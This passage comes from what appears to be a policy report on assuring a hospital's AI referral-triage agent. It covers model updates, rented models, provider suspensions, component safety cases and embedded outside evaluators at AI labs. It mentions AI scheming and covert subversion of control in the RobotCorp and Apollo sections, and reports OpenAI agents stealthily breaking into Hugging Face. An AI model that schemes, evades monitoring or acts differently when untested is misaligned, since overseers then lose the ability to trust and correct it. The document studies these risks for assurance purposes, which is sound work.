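The 300 clean letters are evidence about the version of the system that read them. If the contractor rewrites the prompt a week later, those results apply to the new version only if someone can explain why the change doesn't affect triage. This is often harder than it looks, because a new sentence telling the agent to watch for one dangerous condition may make it more likely to miss another, and nobody can tell whether it does by reading the sentence.

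Small changes to the system around an unchanged model can have similar effects. Brundage and colleagues mention enabling a new tool, relaxing a filter and changing the rules that decide which model handles a request. They call the result configuration drift, because the system in use gradually becomes different from the one the auditors examined.

A new model can also make an existing test less reliable. OpenAI observes that test settings that seemed realistic to one generation of models may be easy for the next to recognize as artificial, and that evidence that justified confidence in one generation may not be enough for the next. After a major update, an assessor may therefore need to improve the test as well as rerun it.

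For findings to lapse as Brundage and colleagues propose, each certificate would need to name the model version, the safety settings, how people use the system, and the kinds of change that require a new assessment. Such a change would downgrade or flag the certificate until someone had reviewed it. Aviation has a similar rule. If an organisation's activities change so that it no longer meets the requirements, its approval must be amended.

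They also suggest checking things more often the faster they change. Auditors would examine things that change slowly, such as a company's safety culture, once or twice a year, and would do a separate review after a new release or a serious incident. Automatic monitoring would cover the fastest-changing things, such as the system's settings and daily behaviour. They acknowledge that experts do not yet agree on how large a change should trigger reassessment. For the referral agent, a workable list might look like this:

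| What changes | Who is likely to notice first | What the assessor repeats |
|---|---|---|
| The underlying model | The model provider | The full test, on letters that the contractor has not seen |
| The prompt | The contractor | A comparison of the old and new versions on recent letters |
| The laboratory system | The hospital's IT staff | The tests with broken, late and misfiled results |
| The clinics that use the agent | Hospital managers | The full test, on the new clinic's own letters |
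| The letters, for instance because more doctors draft them with AI | Whoever watches the weekly figures | A fresh sample of recent letters |
| The nurse's workload | The nurse | The search for planted urgent letters |
| Nothing visible, but a patient comes to harm | The patient's doctors | Whatever the investigation points to, with the claim suspended until it ends |

The assessor can compare two prompts without much specialist time by running both versions on the latest 6,000 letters and asking specialists to read only those that the two versions rank differently. If there are 40 of them, the specialists can finish in a day or two. The comparison can show that the new version is no worse than the old one, but not that either is good, because it will not reveal mistakes that both versions make.

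Automatic monitoring has similar limits. If the agent flags about 385 letters in a normal week, chance alone will move that figure by about 20 either way. A fall to 300 would clearly indicate a fault. But if the agent began to miss 1 per cent of urgent letters, it would flag only four fewer a week, and nobody would notice. Weekly figures can reveal a broken laboratory link but not a slightly worse model, so they cannot replace the test after an update.

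If every change cancelled the certificate and each new test took three months, an agent that changed four times a year would never have a valid certificate. Brundage and colleagues warn auditors against reacting too readily to changes, but a hospital that ignores small ones may end up with a very different agent from the one it tested. One solution is to keep the tested version in service while the new one reads the same post in the background, and to switch only after the assessor has compared them. The contractor can do this with its own prompts and tools, but with the model only if the old version remains available.

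## What can be assured when the model belongs to someone else?

Much about a rented model is outside the contractor's control, including how long the provider keeps an old version available for comparison with a new one.

### What the contractor cannot see or fix

The contractor knows a rented model only from its answers and from what the provider publishes. It does not know what text the provider used for training, so if it tests the agent on published case reports, a high score may mean only that the training data included the cases and their diagnoses. It also has no access to the weights, so if the model treats "a curtain over one eye" as unimportant, the contractor can add an instruction to work around the error but cannot find its cause. The provider may also have unpublished test results showing that the model overlooks details in long documents, and the contractor will learn this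 only when the agent mishandles a long letter.

Providers can also change what customers get without telling them. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a safeguard that sent some requests about advanced AI development to a less capable model. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, reported that users saw no sign of the switch. Anthropic had disclosed the safeguard in the model's system card, a 319-page safety document. After AI researchers protested, the company apologised and made the switch visible. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction.

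Referral letters would not have triggered this safeguard, which Anthropic said left the vast majority of coding and machine learning work unaffected. But a contractor that had tested Fable 5 could not have been sure that every answer came from that model. A greater risk for a hospital would be a hidden filter against biological weapons that misclassified a letter about an infected laboratory worker as a request about pathogens.

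Some changes in a model's performance have no agreed explanation. In April 2026 Anthropic admitted to performance problems with Claude, and Fortune (2026) reported widespread speculation that the company was rationing scarce computing power. Anthropic said demand had stretched its infrastructure, particularly at peak hours. A contractor whose agent made more mistakes that month could have measured the decline but not established its cause.

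### When the model disappears

Belo, an Argentine firm whose app handles international transfers and prepaid cards, lost its access to Claude that same month. Its chief technology officer, Pato Molina, described the suspension on X as it happened. Financial Express' *Claude ‘takes down’ fintech startup as Anthropic suspends over 60 accounts* reproduces the email in which Anthropic said that automated systems had detected many signs of policy violations and that staff had reviewed them. The email did not specify which rule Belo had broken, and Belo could appeal only through an online form.

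Access returned more than 15 hours after Molina's complaint spread online, according to Mint's *Fintech CTO slams Anthropic over mass Claude suspensions*. Anthropic apologised, and Molina wrote that the suspension was apparently a false positive. If so, the staff review mentioned in the email missed the mistake. Molina partly credited the publicity for the reversal, and a hospital contractor with few followers could not count on similar attention.

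Molina posted that the suspension left more than 60 people at Belo without a tool they used for work, along with its integrations and conversation histories. Davis and colleagues describe this as a disruption to more than 60 of Belo's "downstream accounts", which might suggest that its customers lost a service, but Molina did not say that the payment app had stopped. The case is good evidence of how abruptly a provider can cut off a customer, but it is not an example of a product failing because its model had gone.

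Belo also had access to Google's Gemini, but Molina explained that switching would mean losing conversation histories and the processes the firm had built around Claude, so a second subscription was a poor substitute for a fallback prepared in advance.

Two months later, a US government order caused a much longer interruption. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order, received on 12 June, required the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) records that access returned the next day. McCann's *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* (2026) warned businesses that the models had come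 back with new safeguards and changes to access. A contractor that had tested its agent on Fable 5 before the suspension would therefore have needed to test it again in July.

The hospital in the example receives about 200,000 letters a year. A 15-hour interruption would delay some 340 of them, which the consultants could read the next day. A 19-day interruption would delay about 10,400, roughly 1,000 of them urgent. At two minutes a letter, the consultants would need nearly 350 hours to read them, and the hospital may have reassigned those hours to clinics once the agent took over the letters.

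The two interruptions call for different fallbacks. In June, Anthropic's other models stayed available, so a contractor could have switched to one of them. Belo lost all access to Claude and would have needed another company's model. A contractor can prepare for both by testing a second provider's model before the agent goes into service. Testing the second model costs less than testing the first, because the expensive part is having specialists settle the correct answer for each letter, and the same answers can be used for both models.

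### What the contractor still controls

The contractor decides what the model reads, what it may do and what happens to its answers. The contractor can check that a letter has arrived complete before the model sees it. It can give the agent permission to place a letter in a queue but not to close a referral or write to a patient. Ordinary code can reject any answer other than "urgent" or "routine" and send that letter to the nurse. The nurse can check a sample of the letters the agent did not flag. If the model does not answer, the letter can go to a consultant or to the second model.

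*Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026), a review of safeguards for AI agents, finds that rules and filters mostly act when an agent reasons or takes an action, while training methods also influence how it plans and what it remembers. Measures such as strict access checks and supply-chain protection reach almost every stage, but no single type of safeguard covers all of them. A contractor that rents its model may have little use for the training methods, because they change the model itself.

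### How older fields use parts they cannot inspect

Makers of medical devices faced a similar problem long before language models. IEC 62304, the international standard for medical device software, uses the term "software of unknown provenance" for generally available software that wasn't developed for medical devices, such as a commercial database, and for older software without adequate development records. Manufacturers may build such software into a device if they do some extra work.

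The manufacturer must record the item's name, maker and exact version. If the software could contribute to an injury, the manufacturer must also specify what the device needs the item to do and what hardware and software the item needs to run. If a failure of the item could lead to a hazardous situation, the manufacturer must review the supplier's published list of known faults for that version and judge whether any matter. It also needs a plan for updates and for the end of the supplier's support. Another standard, ISO 13485, covers suppliers, and Davis and colleagues note that device makers audit suppliers under it to check that parts from outside vendors fit together satisfactorily.

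Under these rules, the manufacturer vouches only for a device that uses a few functions of one version of the database and has protection against the failures that could hurt someone. The referral agent's contractor could use the same method, whether or not regulators class the agent as a medical device.

Under ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, a supplier can develop a part without knowing which car it will go into. The standard calls such a part a safety element out of context. The supplier writes down its assumptions about the vehicle, such as that another system will cut the power if the part overheats, and shows that the part is safe if they hold. The car maker must then check every assumption against its own design. If one is false, somebody has to change the part or the vehicle, or show that the difference does no harm.

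The method fails if the supplier omits an assumption. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) points out that safety standards require techniques for identifying assumptions but leave implicit the argument that these techniques find them all. An assurance case (a safety case is one type) is a structured argument that makes this reasoning explicit, so a reviewer can ask whether the supplier considered how the manufacturer would install the part.

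A complete list of assumptions is hard to write even for a simple machine. McDermid and colleagues describe a flat electric motor for cars that one of them advised on. A car might have one at every wheel, one at each rear wheel, one on the rear axle, or one on the rear axle plus one at each front wheel. McDermid and colleagues found it harder to analyse all these arrangements than one actual design.

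### Where the comparison breaks down

There is no obvious limit to the number of arrangements in which a general-purpose model can be used. The same model may sort referrals and write robot software, and its provider cannot list assumptions for uses it has never heard of. Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026), in *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, found this difficulty in cars, where an AI lab builds a language model as a general tool and the firm that deploys it must assure it for a specific use. They concluded that current schemes for letting language models take part in driving control face significant obstacles in real-time, safety-critical use. Some are ordinary engineering limits such as slow responses, and others concern whether the model behaves as its users intend.

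A database also has a specification, so everyone can agree that it has failed if it returns the wrong record. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) explains that nobody can fully specify what a machine-learning component should do, because it learns from inherently incomplete examples, yet the car standard's development process assumes a full specification. Such a component can also create a hazard without malfunctioning. If the referral agent's model misreads an unusual description of vision loss, the provider has no defect to add to a list of known faults. At best, it could publish how often the model makes such mistakes with texts of a certain kind.

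IEC 62304, the medical device standard, also relies on software staying the same until somebody updates it. A database on the hospital's own server stays the same, but a model on a provider's server may not, as Fable 5's users discovered. A contractor that recorded "Fable 5" as the exact version would have formally complied with the standard's rule without getting the protection the rule is meant to provide.

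The boundary between the model and its surroundings is also less clear. Neumann and Singh borrow a comparison between a salad, from which a cook can remove one ingredient, and a blended soup, in which nobody can tell which ingredient tastes wrong. The contractor's prompt, the provider's hidden instructions and the text of the letter all influence the same answer. If the agent starts to miss letters after the contractor adds a sentence to the prompt, the sentence and the model may each be harmless in other combinations, so a document about the model alone can provide only limited assurance.

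### A safety case for one component

Barrett and colleagues nevertheless argue that model providers should supply component safety cases, which cover one part of a system and state the conditions under which the claim holds. They reached this proposal by working through an example without one. In the example, a fictional company called RobotCorp makes robots that work beside people in car factories and laboratories. Its chief executive wants a coding agent based on Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 to write the robots' software. The company requires a very low risk of injury and limits losses from faulty code to less than $10 million.

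The safety team had to consider both mistakes and scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues aims its operators do not share. Google DeepMind had published a safety case on scheming in 2025, arguing that the model lacked the abilities needed to cause severe harm that way. The team tried to use it as a component case and found three obstacles.

Google DeepMind's claim was about use inside Google. The argument relied partly on the company's own staff and systems for overseeing its AI, which a customer who rents the model does not get. The harm threshold was also far too high for RobotCorp. Reviewers took "severe harm" to mean more than $1 billion, while RobotCorp's limit was $10 million, so a $50 million accident would exceed RobotCorp's limit without contradicting Google DeepMind's claim. Finally, Google DeepMind and later reviewers had identified weaknesses in the case that nobody had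 resolved. One was that the tools and memory around a model might give it abilities that it lacked in the tests, and RobotCorp would be adding its own tools and memory.

Google DeepMind did not write the case for customers, so its poor fit for them is not a criticism of its original purpose. One of the RobotCorp researchers had also led the review that found some of the weaknesses, so the complaint about soundness is not fully independent. The other two obstacles are clear from the scope of the claim.

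The team responded by limiting RobotCorp's safety case to the company's own configuration of the agent, including the permissions and controls around it. The team relied on the model without vouching for it. The claim is valid for three months. If Google DeepMind moved from Gemini 2.5 to a version 2.6, the agent would no longer be allowed to add code to the company's products until RobotCorp had validated the new configuration. The team also changed the decision under consideration from whether to deploy the agent to whether to keep investing in controls and evidence. It planned to drop the Google DeepMind argument from the next version of the case.

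Four people worked on the exercise for 12 weeks and gathered no evidence that the new controls would work. The exercise shows that a customer can build a coherent argument around a model it has not inspected, and also how much of the work falls on the customer. Barrett and colleagues consider this burden a major structural problem for a technology with so many users, since each user has to repeat the work.

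They want providers to supply three things with a model:

- conditions of use, meaning the assumptions under which the safety claim holds and what the customer must do to satisfy them;
- known ways in which the model can fail or come under attack, with reliability data, so that customers do not have to discover them from scratch;
- test results on the model's capabilities in a form that customers can use to design their controls, valid only for a named configuration.

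They compare this with the safety manuals that accompany parts certified under IEC 61508, the assumptions of use in ISO 26262, and the application conditions that EN 50129 requires for railway equipment. For the referral agent, a component case might state how often the model omits a fact when it reads a four-page letter, how often it gives different answers when it reads the same letter twice, and which settings produced those figures. The contractor would still have to test the agent on the clinic's letters, but it would know which failures to look for.

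It is less clear what the main claim of such a case could be. A case that the model is unable to cause harm would be the most useful to customers, but Barrett and colleagues expect such arguments to stop working for the most capable models. They point to the stealth of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A case that the model is safe everywhere because it reliably does what people intend would serve as well, but they know of none. It may be more realistic for a provider to cover a single class of use, such as reading one document and returning one of two labels without access to tools. That would cover most of what the referral agent's model does, but RobotCorp's coding agent does much more.

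### What customers receive now

According to Barrett and colleagues, developers of the most capable models do not currently provide component safety cases. Customers get system cards and contract terms, both written for other purposes. The documents and policies around Fable 5's release show how such material differs from a component safety case.

| What a component safety case would contain | What Fable 5's customers had in June 2026 |
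|---|---|
| Conditions under which a safety claim holds | Rules about forbidden uses, including a ban on using the model to build competing AI systems |
| Ways in which the model fails, with rates that a customer can use | A 319-page system card, and a report that outsiders and staff had tested the safeguards against misuse for thousands of hours |
| Results tied to a named configuration | A model name, behind which some requests went to a different model |
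| Notice of changes that end the claim | A disclosure in the card, then a public correction after complaints |

The misuse tests matter to the public, but they are little help to a contractor that wants to know whether the model will overlook a line about a patient's eyesight. The terms also protect the provider more than the customer. The ban on competing systems, which Anthropic told Quiroz-Gutierrez is standard across the industry, could affect safety work. For example, a contractor that wanted to train a small fallback model on the agent's past answers would first have to find out whether the provider counted that as competition.

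A change in the model provider's terms can also make a contractor's promise false. Anthropic said in June that it required customer data to be kept for 30 days with Fable, a policy change meant to help it study attempts to get round the safeguards. A contractor that had promised the hospital that the provider would keep no patient letters would have had to withdraw that promise or use another model. The hospital should therefore ask to see the provider's terms as well as the contractor's, and ask who will tell it when they change.

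### What the contractor could sign

The contractor's statements about the referral agent depend to very different degrees on the model.

| Claim | What it depends on | Can the contractor sign it? |
|---|---|---|
| A letter with a blank test result always goes to the nurse | The contractor's code | Yes, whichever model it uses |
| The agent cannot close a referral | Permissions in the hospital's systems | Yes, once the hospital's IT staff confirm them |
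| The agent misses fewer than 1 in 200 urgent letters | Tests with one version of the model | Yes, for that version and a limited time |
| Patients' letters stay confidential | The provider's security as well as the contractor's | Only for its own part |
| The model behaves the same when nobody is testing it | The model's training | No |
| The model will be available next winter | The provider, and possibly a government | No, but it can promise a fallback |

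The strongest statement that the contractor could honestly sign might therefore read as follows.

> From 1 March to 31 May 2027, in the adult rheumatology clinic, version 3 of the referral agent will place fewer than 1 in 200 urgent referrals in the routine queue. This applies to the model version named in the schedule and to letters like those of the past three months. We have 95 per cent confidence in this claim, based on a random sample of 600 urgent letters from the clinic's post, of which the agent missed none. Whatever the model does, the agent cannot close a referral or contact a patient, and any letter that has a missing test result or gets no valid answer within ten minutes goes to the nurse. If the provider withdraws or changes the model, the claim about missed referrals ends. We will tell the hospital within one working day of learning of this, and the clinic's consultants will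 read all letters until we have tested a replacement. We make no claim about the model's training, the provider's security or any other clinic.

The phrase "of learning of the change" is the weakest part of the statement, because the provider may not announce a change. The contractor can check for changes by running the same 200 urgent letters through the agent every night and looking for new misses. If a change makes the model miss 1 urgent letter in 100, the test has an 87 per cent chance of including at least one affected letter. If it makes the model miss 1 in 1,000, the chance is only 18 per cent. Repeating the test the next night adds little, because the letters are the same. The contractor can promise to notice large changes quickly, but for small ones it needs the provider to commit to serving one version and to give notice before replacing it.

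The statement is more useful to the hospital than a rival's promise that its agent is safe, though the hospital may find it disappointing by comparison. The hospital can check almost every part of the statement, and the disclaimer about the provider's security shows a gap that the hospital must close some other way.

### Does someone have to audit the model first?

Brundage and colleagues would regard the gap as serious. They state in a single sentence, without further argument, that an audit of the contractor cannot be fully credible until someone has audited the model. They do not think an audit of the model would be enough by itself.

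Only someone with access to the provider can confirm which model handles the contractor's requests or check how the provider protects the hospital letters that pass through its servers. Tests run without that access may also miss behaviour that is rare or that appears only when the inputs don't look like a test. One audit of a provider could serve thousands of customers, whereas each hospital that relies on outside tests has to pay for its own.

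McDermid and colleagues start with the application rather than the model. They argue that nobody can assess the benefit or risk of a capability outside its application, and that engineers control risk mainly through a system's architecture, using backups and varied designs so that no single failure causes harm. They note that in tests of general-purpose models, attempts to get round safeguards have succeeded in tens of per cent of cases, while traditional safety targets can be one failure in a million. Whether that gap is unacceptable, they say, depends on what people use the model for. They also want providers to pass on what they learn about how models fail, so they disagree with Brundage and colleagues more about where to start than about whether to look at the model.

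Architecture can compensate for a model's failure only if something other than the model can recognise it. Ordinary code can detect a blank result or a missing answer every time, so the agent can be safe against those failures with any model. Misreadings are harder to detect. Suppose the model misses 1 urgent letter in 200, and the contractor adds a word search that sends letters mentioning jaw pain or loss of vision to the nurse. If the search catches three quarters of the letters that the model misses, the rate falls to 1 in 800. But the search will tend to miss the same oddly worded letters that the model misreads, so in the worst case the rate remains 1 in 200. The hospital could remove nearly all of the remaining risk by having a consultant read every letter, but then it would not need the agent.

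"Fully credible" is too strict a condition for the claim about missed referrals. The contractor has measured the agent on the clinic's own letters, and an audit of the provider's whole company would add little to that figure. Running the agent in the background on real post also gives the model few signs that it is being tested. The condition is much more persuasive for confidentiality, which the contractor cannot measure, and for the identity of the model, which the nightly letters can only partly check.

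The case for auditing the model grows stronger as the agent gains permissions. An agent that can only choose between two queues has few ways to do harm that a check of 600 letters would not reveal. An agent that can cancel appointments, write to patients and order tests has many more, and a rare failure could affect hundreds of people before anyone noticed. A hospital that cannot get evidence about the model can partly compensate by keeping the agent's permissions narrow. If the contractor later asks to let the agent discharge patients without a nurse, the hospital should want to see an audit of the model first.

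## What changes when the contractor also owns the model?

A hospital that wants better evidence about the model could hire a contractor from the same corporate group as the model provider. Someone in that group can read the training records, and the contractor does not have to wait for another company to announce an update. But the group also decides which faults to investigate and what to tell the hospital about them.

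### The deployment companies

In May 2026, OpenAI launched the OpenAI Deployment Company, which it majority-owns and controls, with more than $4 billion of initial investment (OpenAI, 2026). The company's 19 partners are investment firms, consultancies and system integrators, led by the private equity firm TPG. OpenAI also agreed to buy Tomoro, which has built AI systems for Tesco and Virgin Atlantic, to supply about 150 engineers and deployment specialists. These staff work inside the client's organisation, where they look for the tasks AI would help with most, choose a few with the client's managers, and connect OpenAI's models to the client's data, tools and controls.

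A week earlier, Anthropic had announced a similar firm with the investment firms Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman and Goldman Sachs (*Building a new enterprise AI services company*, 2026). The new firm launched in July as Ode with Anthropic. According to Hellman & Friedman (2026), its core is the team of Fractional AI, an engineering firm acquired in May, and engineers from Anthropic. Ode serves mid-sized organisations, including regional health systems. Anthropic's example of a typical job is for a network of physician practices whose clinicians lose hours each day to paperwork, so the hospital with the referral agent is the kind of client Ode wants.

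The two firms have different ties to the model. OpenAI controls its deployment company, which it describes both as a standalone business unit and as an extension of itself. Ode's founders call it a standalone company and did not publish their ownership shares at launch. A hospital that hires Ode therefore gets a contractor that has close ties to the model provider, Anthropic, but may have no power to make it change the model. A hospital that hires either firm should ask whether the contractor's engineers can open the training records themselves or can only ask someone at the lab about them.

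Neither OpenAI nor Ode's founders said at launch whether a client may use a rival's model, and they described the work entirely in terms of their own models. Neither offered clients an outside assessment of the finished system. OpenAI's engineers test what they build, but that is first-party assurance, with the strengths and weaknesses of any builder's own analysis.

The Decoder's *OpenAI lures private equity firms with guaranteed returns in race against Anthropic* cites a Reuters story, based on unnamed sources, that OpenAI was offering private equity firms a guaranteed minimum return of 17.5 per cent. The Financial Times later reported the guarantee too, but Reuters could not confirm the details, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI raises over $4 billion for new enterprise deployment venture*. Such a guarantee would put OpenAI under pressure to sell quickly. OpenAI did not mention one in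 its announcement, and the conflicts of interest below exist whether or not it made one.

Both labs got their first engineers by buying independent contractors, and OpenAI plans to spend part of its $4 billion on more acquisitions. A hospital that hired Fractional AI in April 2026 would have had a contractor with ties to Anthropic by the summer, even though it hadn't chosen one. A client concerned about such a change can ask for a clause that lets it leave or bring in its own assessor if a model provider buys a stake in the contractor.

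### What the hospital gains

A contractor that owns the model can look for the cause of a fault inside it. If the referral agent ranks a letter about "a curtain over one eye" as routine, the contractor can test versions of the model saved during training to find out when the mistake began, then train the model further on better examples. If a test uses published case reports, the contractor can also search the training data for them and remove from the test any that appear there.

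A contractor that owns the model can also spot faults that are too rare for one hospital to recognise. Suppose a certain phrase makes the agent misread 1 urgent letter in 50,000. A hospital with 20,000 urgent referrals a year would see the fault about once every two and a half years and would probably put it down to chance. Forty such hospitals would have about 16 cases a year, so a contractor serving all of them could notice the pattern even with a rented model. But it would not know that an insurer's agent on the same model was making a similar mistake. The model's provider receives requests from all these customers but usually cannot tell which answers were wrong. A company that both supplies the model and builds the agents can combine the two kinds of information, if its contracts and privacy law allow it to compare clients' records.

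A contractor that owns the model also knows when it will change, while one that rents it may have to detect the change with its own tests. A contractor in the provider's corporate group could promise 60 days' notice and keep the old version running until an assessor has compared it with the new one. A contractor outside the group would need the provider's agreement to make that promise.

These powers may be less useful in practice than they sound. More than a million businesses use OpenAI's products, and a change to the shared model would affect many of them, so OpenAI is unlikely to retrain it for one hospital's letters. Its engineers may instead add a line to the prompt, as any contractor could, or train a separate copy of the model for the hospital, which somebody then has to maintain. Fixes made to the shared model for other customers may also alter how the agent reads referrals.

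OpenAI promises clients systems "designed to improve as new models, tools, and deployment patterns come online". After each update, the hospital's claim about version 3 of its agent would no longer apply to the agent in use, so the contract should delay each update until someone has repeated the test.

### What the hospital loses

A contractor that rents models can choose among them, while one that belongs to a lab has a reason to use its parent's. The hospital would have trouble noticing a poor choice. If the contractor's model misses 1 urgent letter in 200 and a rival's would miss 1 in 400, the difference is about 50 patients a year. Yet in a test of 600 urgent letters, the contractor's model would miss about three and the rival's one or two, too close to tell them apart. An assessor might need as many as 9,400 urgent letters, nearly half a year's supply, to have an 80 per cent chance of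 detecting the difference.

Specialists would have less to read than that number suggests, since they could skip the letters on which the two models agree. But a contractor that owns its model has little reason to help a client try a competitor's, so the hospital would probably have to pay someone else for that help.

The hospital also loses a party with a reason to complain about the model. A contractor that rents a model may blame it wrongly, and a dispute between the contractor and the model's supplier can waste months of the hospital's time, but it brings evidence into the open.

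An owner can also repair a fault without telling anyone. The next patients are then safer, but the hospital does not learn that it should re-read the letters from the past six months. Suppose that admitting the fault would cost the group $10 million in sales to other customers, and that the hospital's contract adds a $2 million loss if the fault comes out in some other way. Repair costs the same whether or not the group announces it. A group that considers only its own money will announce it if

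q × $12 million ≥ $10 million,

where q is the chance that someone else exposes the fault. That requires a chance of at least 83 per cent. If the contract instead set a $20 million penalty for hiding a known fault, a chance of 33 per cent would be enough. A contractor that rents its model would lose none of those sales and could report the fault freely.

A fault in a popular model may be more likely to be exposed than a fault in one hospital's prompt, because thousands of other customers and researchers use the same model. Their use helps expose general weaknesses, such as skipping details in long documents, but does little to expose a weakness that appears only in British referral letters about inflamed arteries.

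The hospital's owners and advisers may also have a stake in the choice of contractor. Investors in the OpenAI Deployment Company include the consultancies Bain & Company and McKinsey and the integrator Capgemini. OpenAI says its investment and consulting partners sponsor more than 2,000 businesses. If a private equity firm owns both the hospital and a share of the contractor, it profits when the hospital buys from that contractor, and its managers may prefer the contractor for reasons unrelated to patients. A consultancy with a share could recommend an AI project, help to specify it and profit when the hospital signs. The federal purchasing rules against such double roles do not bind a private hospital or its owners.

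Renting the model does not remove this problem. Anthropic names Accenture, Deloitte and PwC as partners that bring Claude to large organisations, and Deloitte and PwC also sell assurance. A firm that earns money by installing Claude has a reason to be lenient when it assesses an agent built on Claude. The hospital can ask everyone who advises on the purchase or assesses the result to declare shares in AI companies, partnerships with them, and income from installing their models.

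| | Contractor rents the model | Contractor belongs to the model provider's group |
|---|---|---|
| Access to training records | Only what the provider publishes | Possible, if the lab opens them to the contractor's engineers |
| Knowledge of faults elsewhere | Its own clients | Potentially every client of the group |
| Power to fix the model | Can work around a fault or change provider | Can retrain the model, though this affects other customers |
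| Notice of updates | Depends on the provider | Can promise it in the contract |
| Incentive when choosing a model | Can pick the best, unless it has a partnership with one provider | Has a reason to pick the group's own |
| Incentive when the model is at fault | Reporting the fault clears the contractor | Reporting the fault may cost the group sales |
| Who can contradict the contractor about the model | The provider, the hospital and its assessor | The hospital, its assessor, and any outsiders whom the lab admits |
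| Who can contradict the provider | The contractor, from tests on the client's own data | Nobody inside the project who works for another company |

A hospital that cares most about confidentiality and stable versions may reasonably prefer a contractor that owns its model, because the owner controls both. If the hospital cares most about hearing bad news early, it has reason to prefer a contractor that rents its model. It can also combine the two approaches by hiring the owner and spending part of the budget on a separate firm that runs a rival model on the same job and reports to the hospital.

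### Letting outsiders into the lab

When the contractor and the provider belong to one group, the main outside check on the model is the embedded assessor, an outside evaluator who works inside an AI company with access to non-public material. The idea gained support after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for such evaluators in an essay about slowing AI development. The same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that outsiders would get "employee-like access" at OpenAI too.

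The White House added a broader pledge on 29 September. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed its Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of checks: controls on the models, an internal team that tests those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee. The accord creates no legal duty, though President Trump called it morally binding. It does not name a common auditor or a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so each company can choose its own evaluator and agree on the scope with them. Amazon and Microsoft, which also sell AI models and engineering services, are not among the six.

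Anthropic has gone furthest, giving six employees of METR, a non-profit that studies whether AI systems could escape human control, company laptops, office space and access roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can demand narrowly defined redactions, and METR can dispute these in public without revealing the redacted content. METR has no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on risks.

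Most of Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights. Its scheme has three tiers, and METR is alone at the top. In the bottom tier, evaluators work on a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons part of a risk report, is currently in this tier. In the middle tier, evaluators get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge.

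Anthropic also compared its arrangement with METR to regulators' practice of stationing inspectors in large banks. Unlike Anthropic, however, a bank cannot choose or dismiss its inspectors.

Anthropic chose Accenture as another embedded evaluator, through Accenture's AI business, Faculty. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that the two companies expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Anthropic says Accenture's experience installing AI for businesses will inform its assessments, and that experience may help Faculty notice faults that matter to clients. But Accenture earns money by installing Claude, so a harsh finding about Claude could hurt that part of its business.

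METR's interests are easier to separate from Anthropic's. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR relies on donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, although the labs give it free access to their models. METR still depends on the labs for future access.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November. The blog thezvi, which the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes, quotes the terms at length.

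| Assessor | What it examines | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and learns from its scores | Narrower than METR had proposed; a second assessment awaits agreement on its scope |
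| Transluce, which studies the behaviour of AI systems | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own tests of whether its models behave as intended | Six weeks; no published results about models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire, which studies the calculations inside models | Training runs, to find and correct faults | Writes mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and publishes some findings as the work goes on |

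Apollo's assignment shows how this kind of assessment works. Apollo starts from four claims, similar to the smaller claims in a safety case: that training did not reward models for subverting control, that strong tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted it during OpenAI's internal use, and that OpenAI could detect it in the models' reasoning. For the first stage, OpenAI gives Apollo selected models, including unreleased ones and versions saved partway through training, along with training data, test results, records of flagged behaviour and conversations with researchers. Apollo can then run its own tests.

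Apollo will report its methods, conclusions and limitations, including questions it could not assess. OpenAI may remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it may not remove information merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals weaken its argument. These terms are clearly better than earlier ones. In June, METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve METR's post about the model GPT-5.6 Sol before publication.

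Under a separate rule, Apollo cannot publish anything based on a conversation with an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. For example, if an engineer mentions that monitoring of one model was switched off for two weeks, and the records Apollo can see do not show the gap, Apollo must ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may publish that it declined and explain how this limits the conclusions, but it cannot tell readers about the gap itself.

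OpenAI has a reasonable security case for some of these limits, because embedded assessors handle material that competitors and foreign governments would like to steal. METR reported two security incidents this year. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models. In the other, attackers systematically probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information, but the incidents show that outside organisations can be targets. Security is a better argument for having assessors work on company machines inside the building, as METR does at Anthropic, than for letting the company choose which employees they may talk to.

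### Objections, replies and three dismissals

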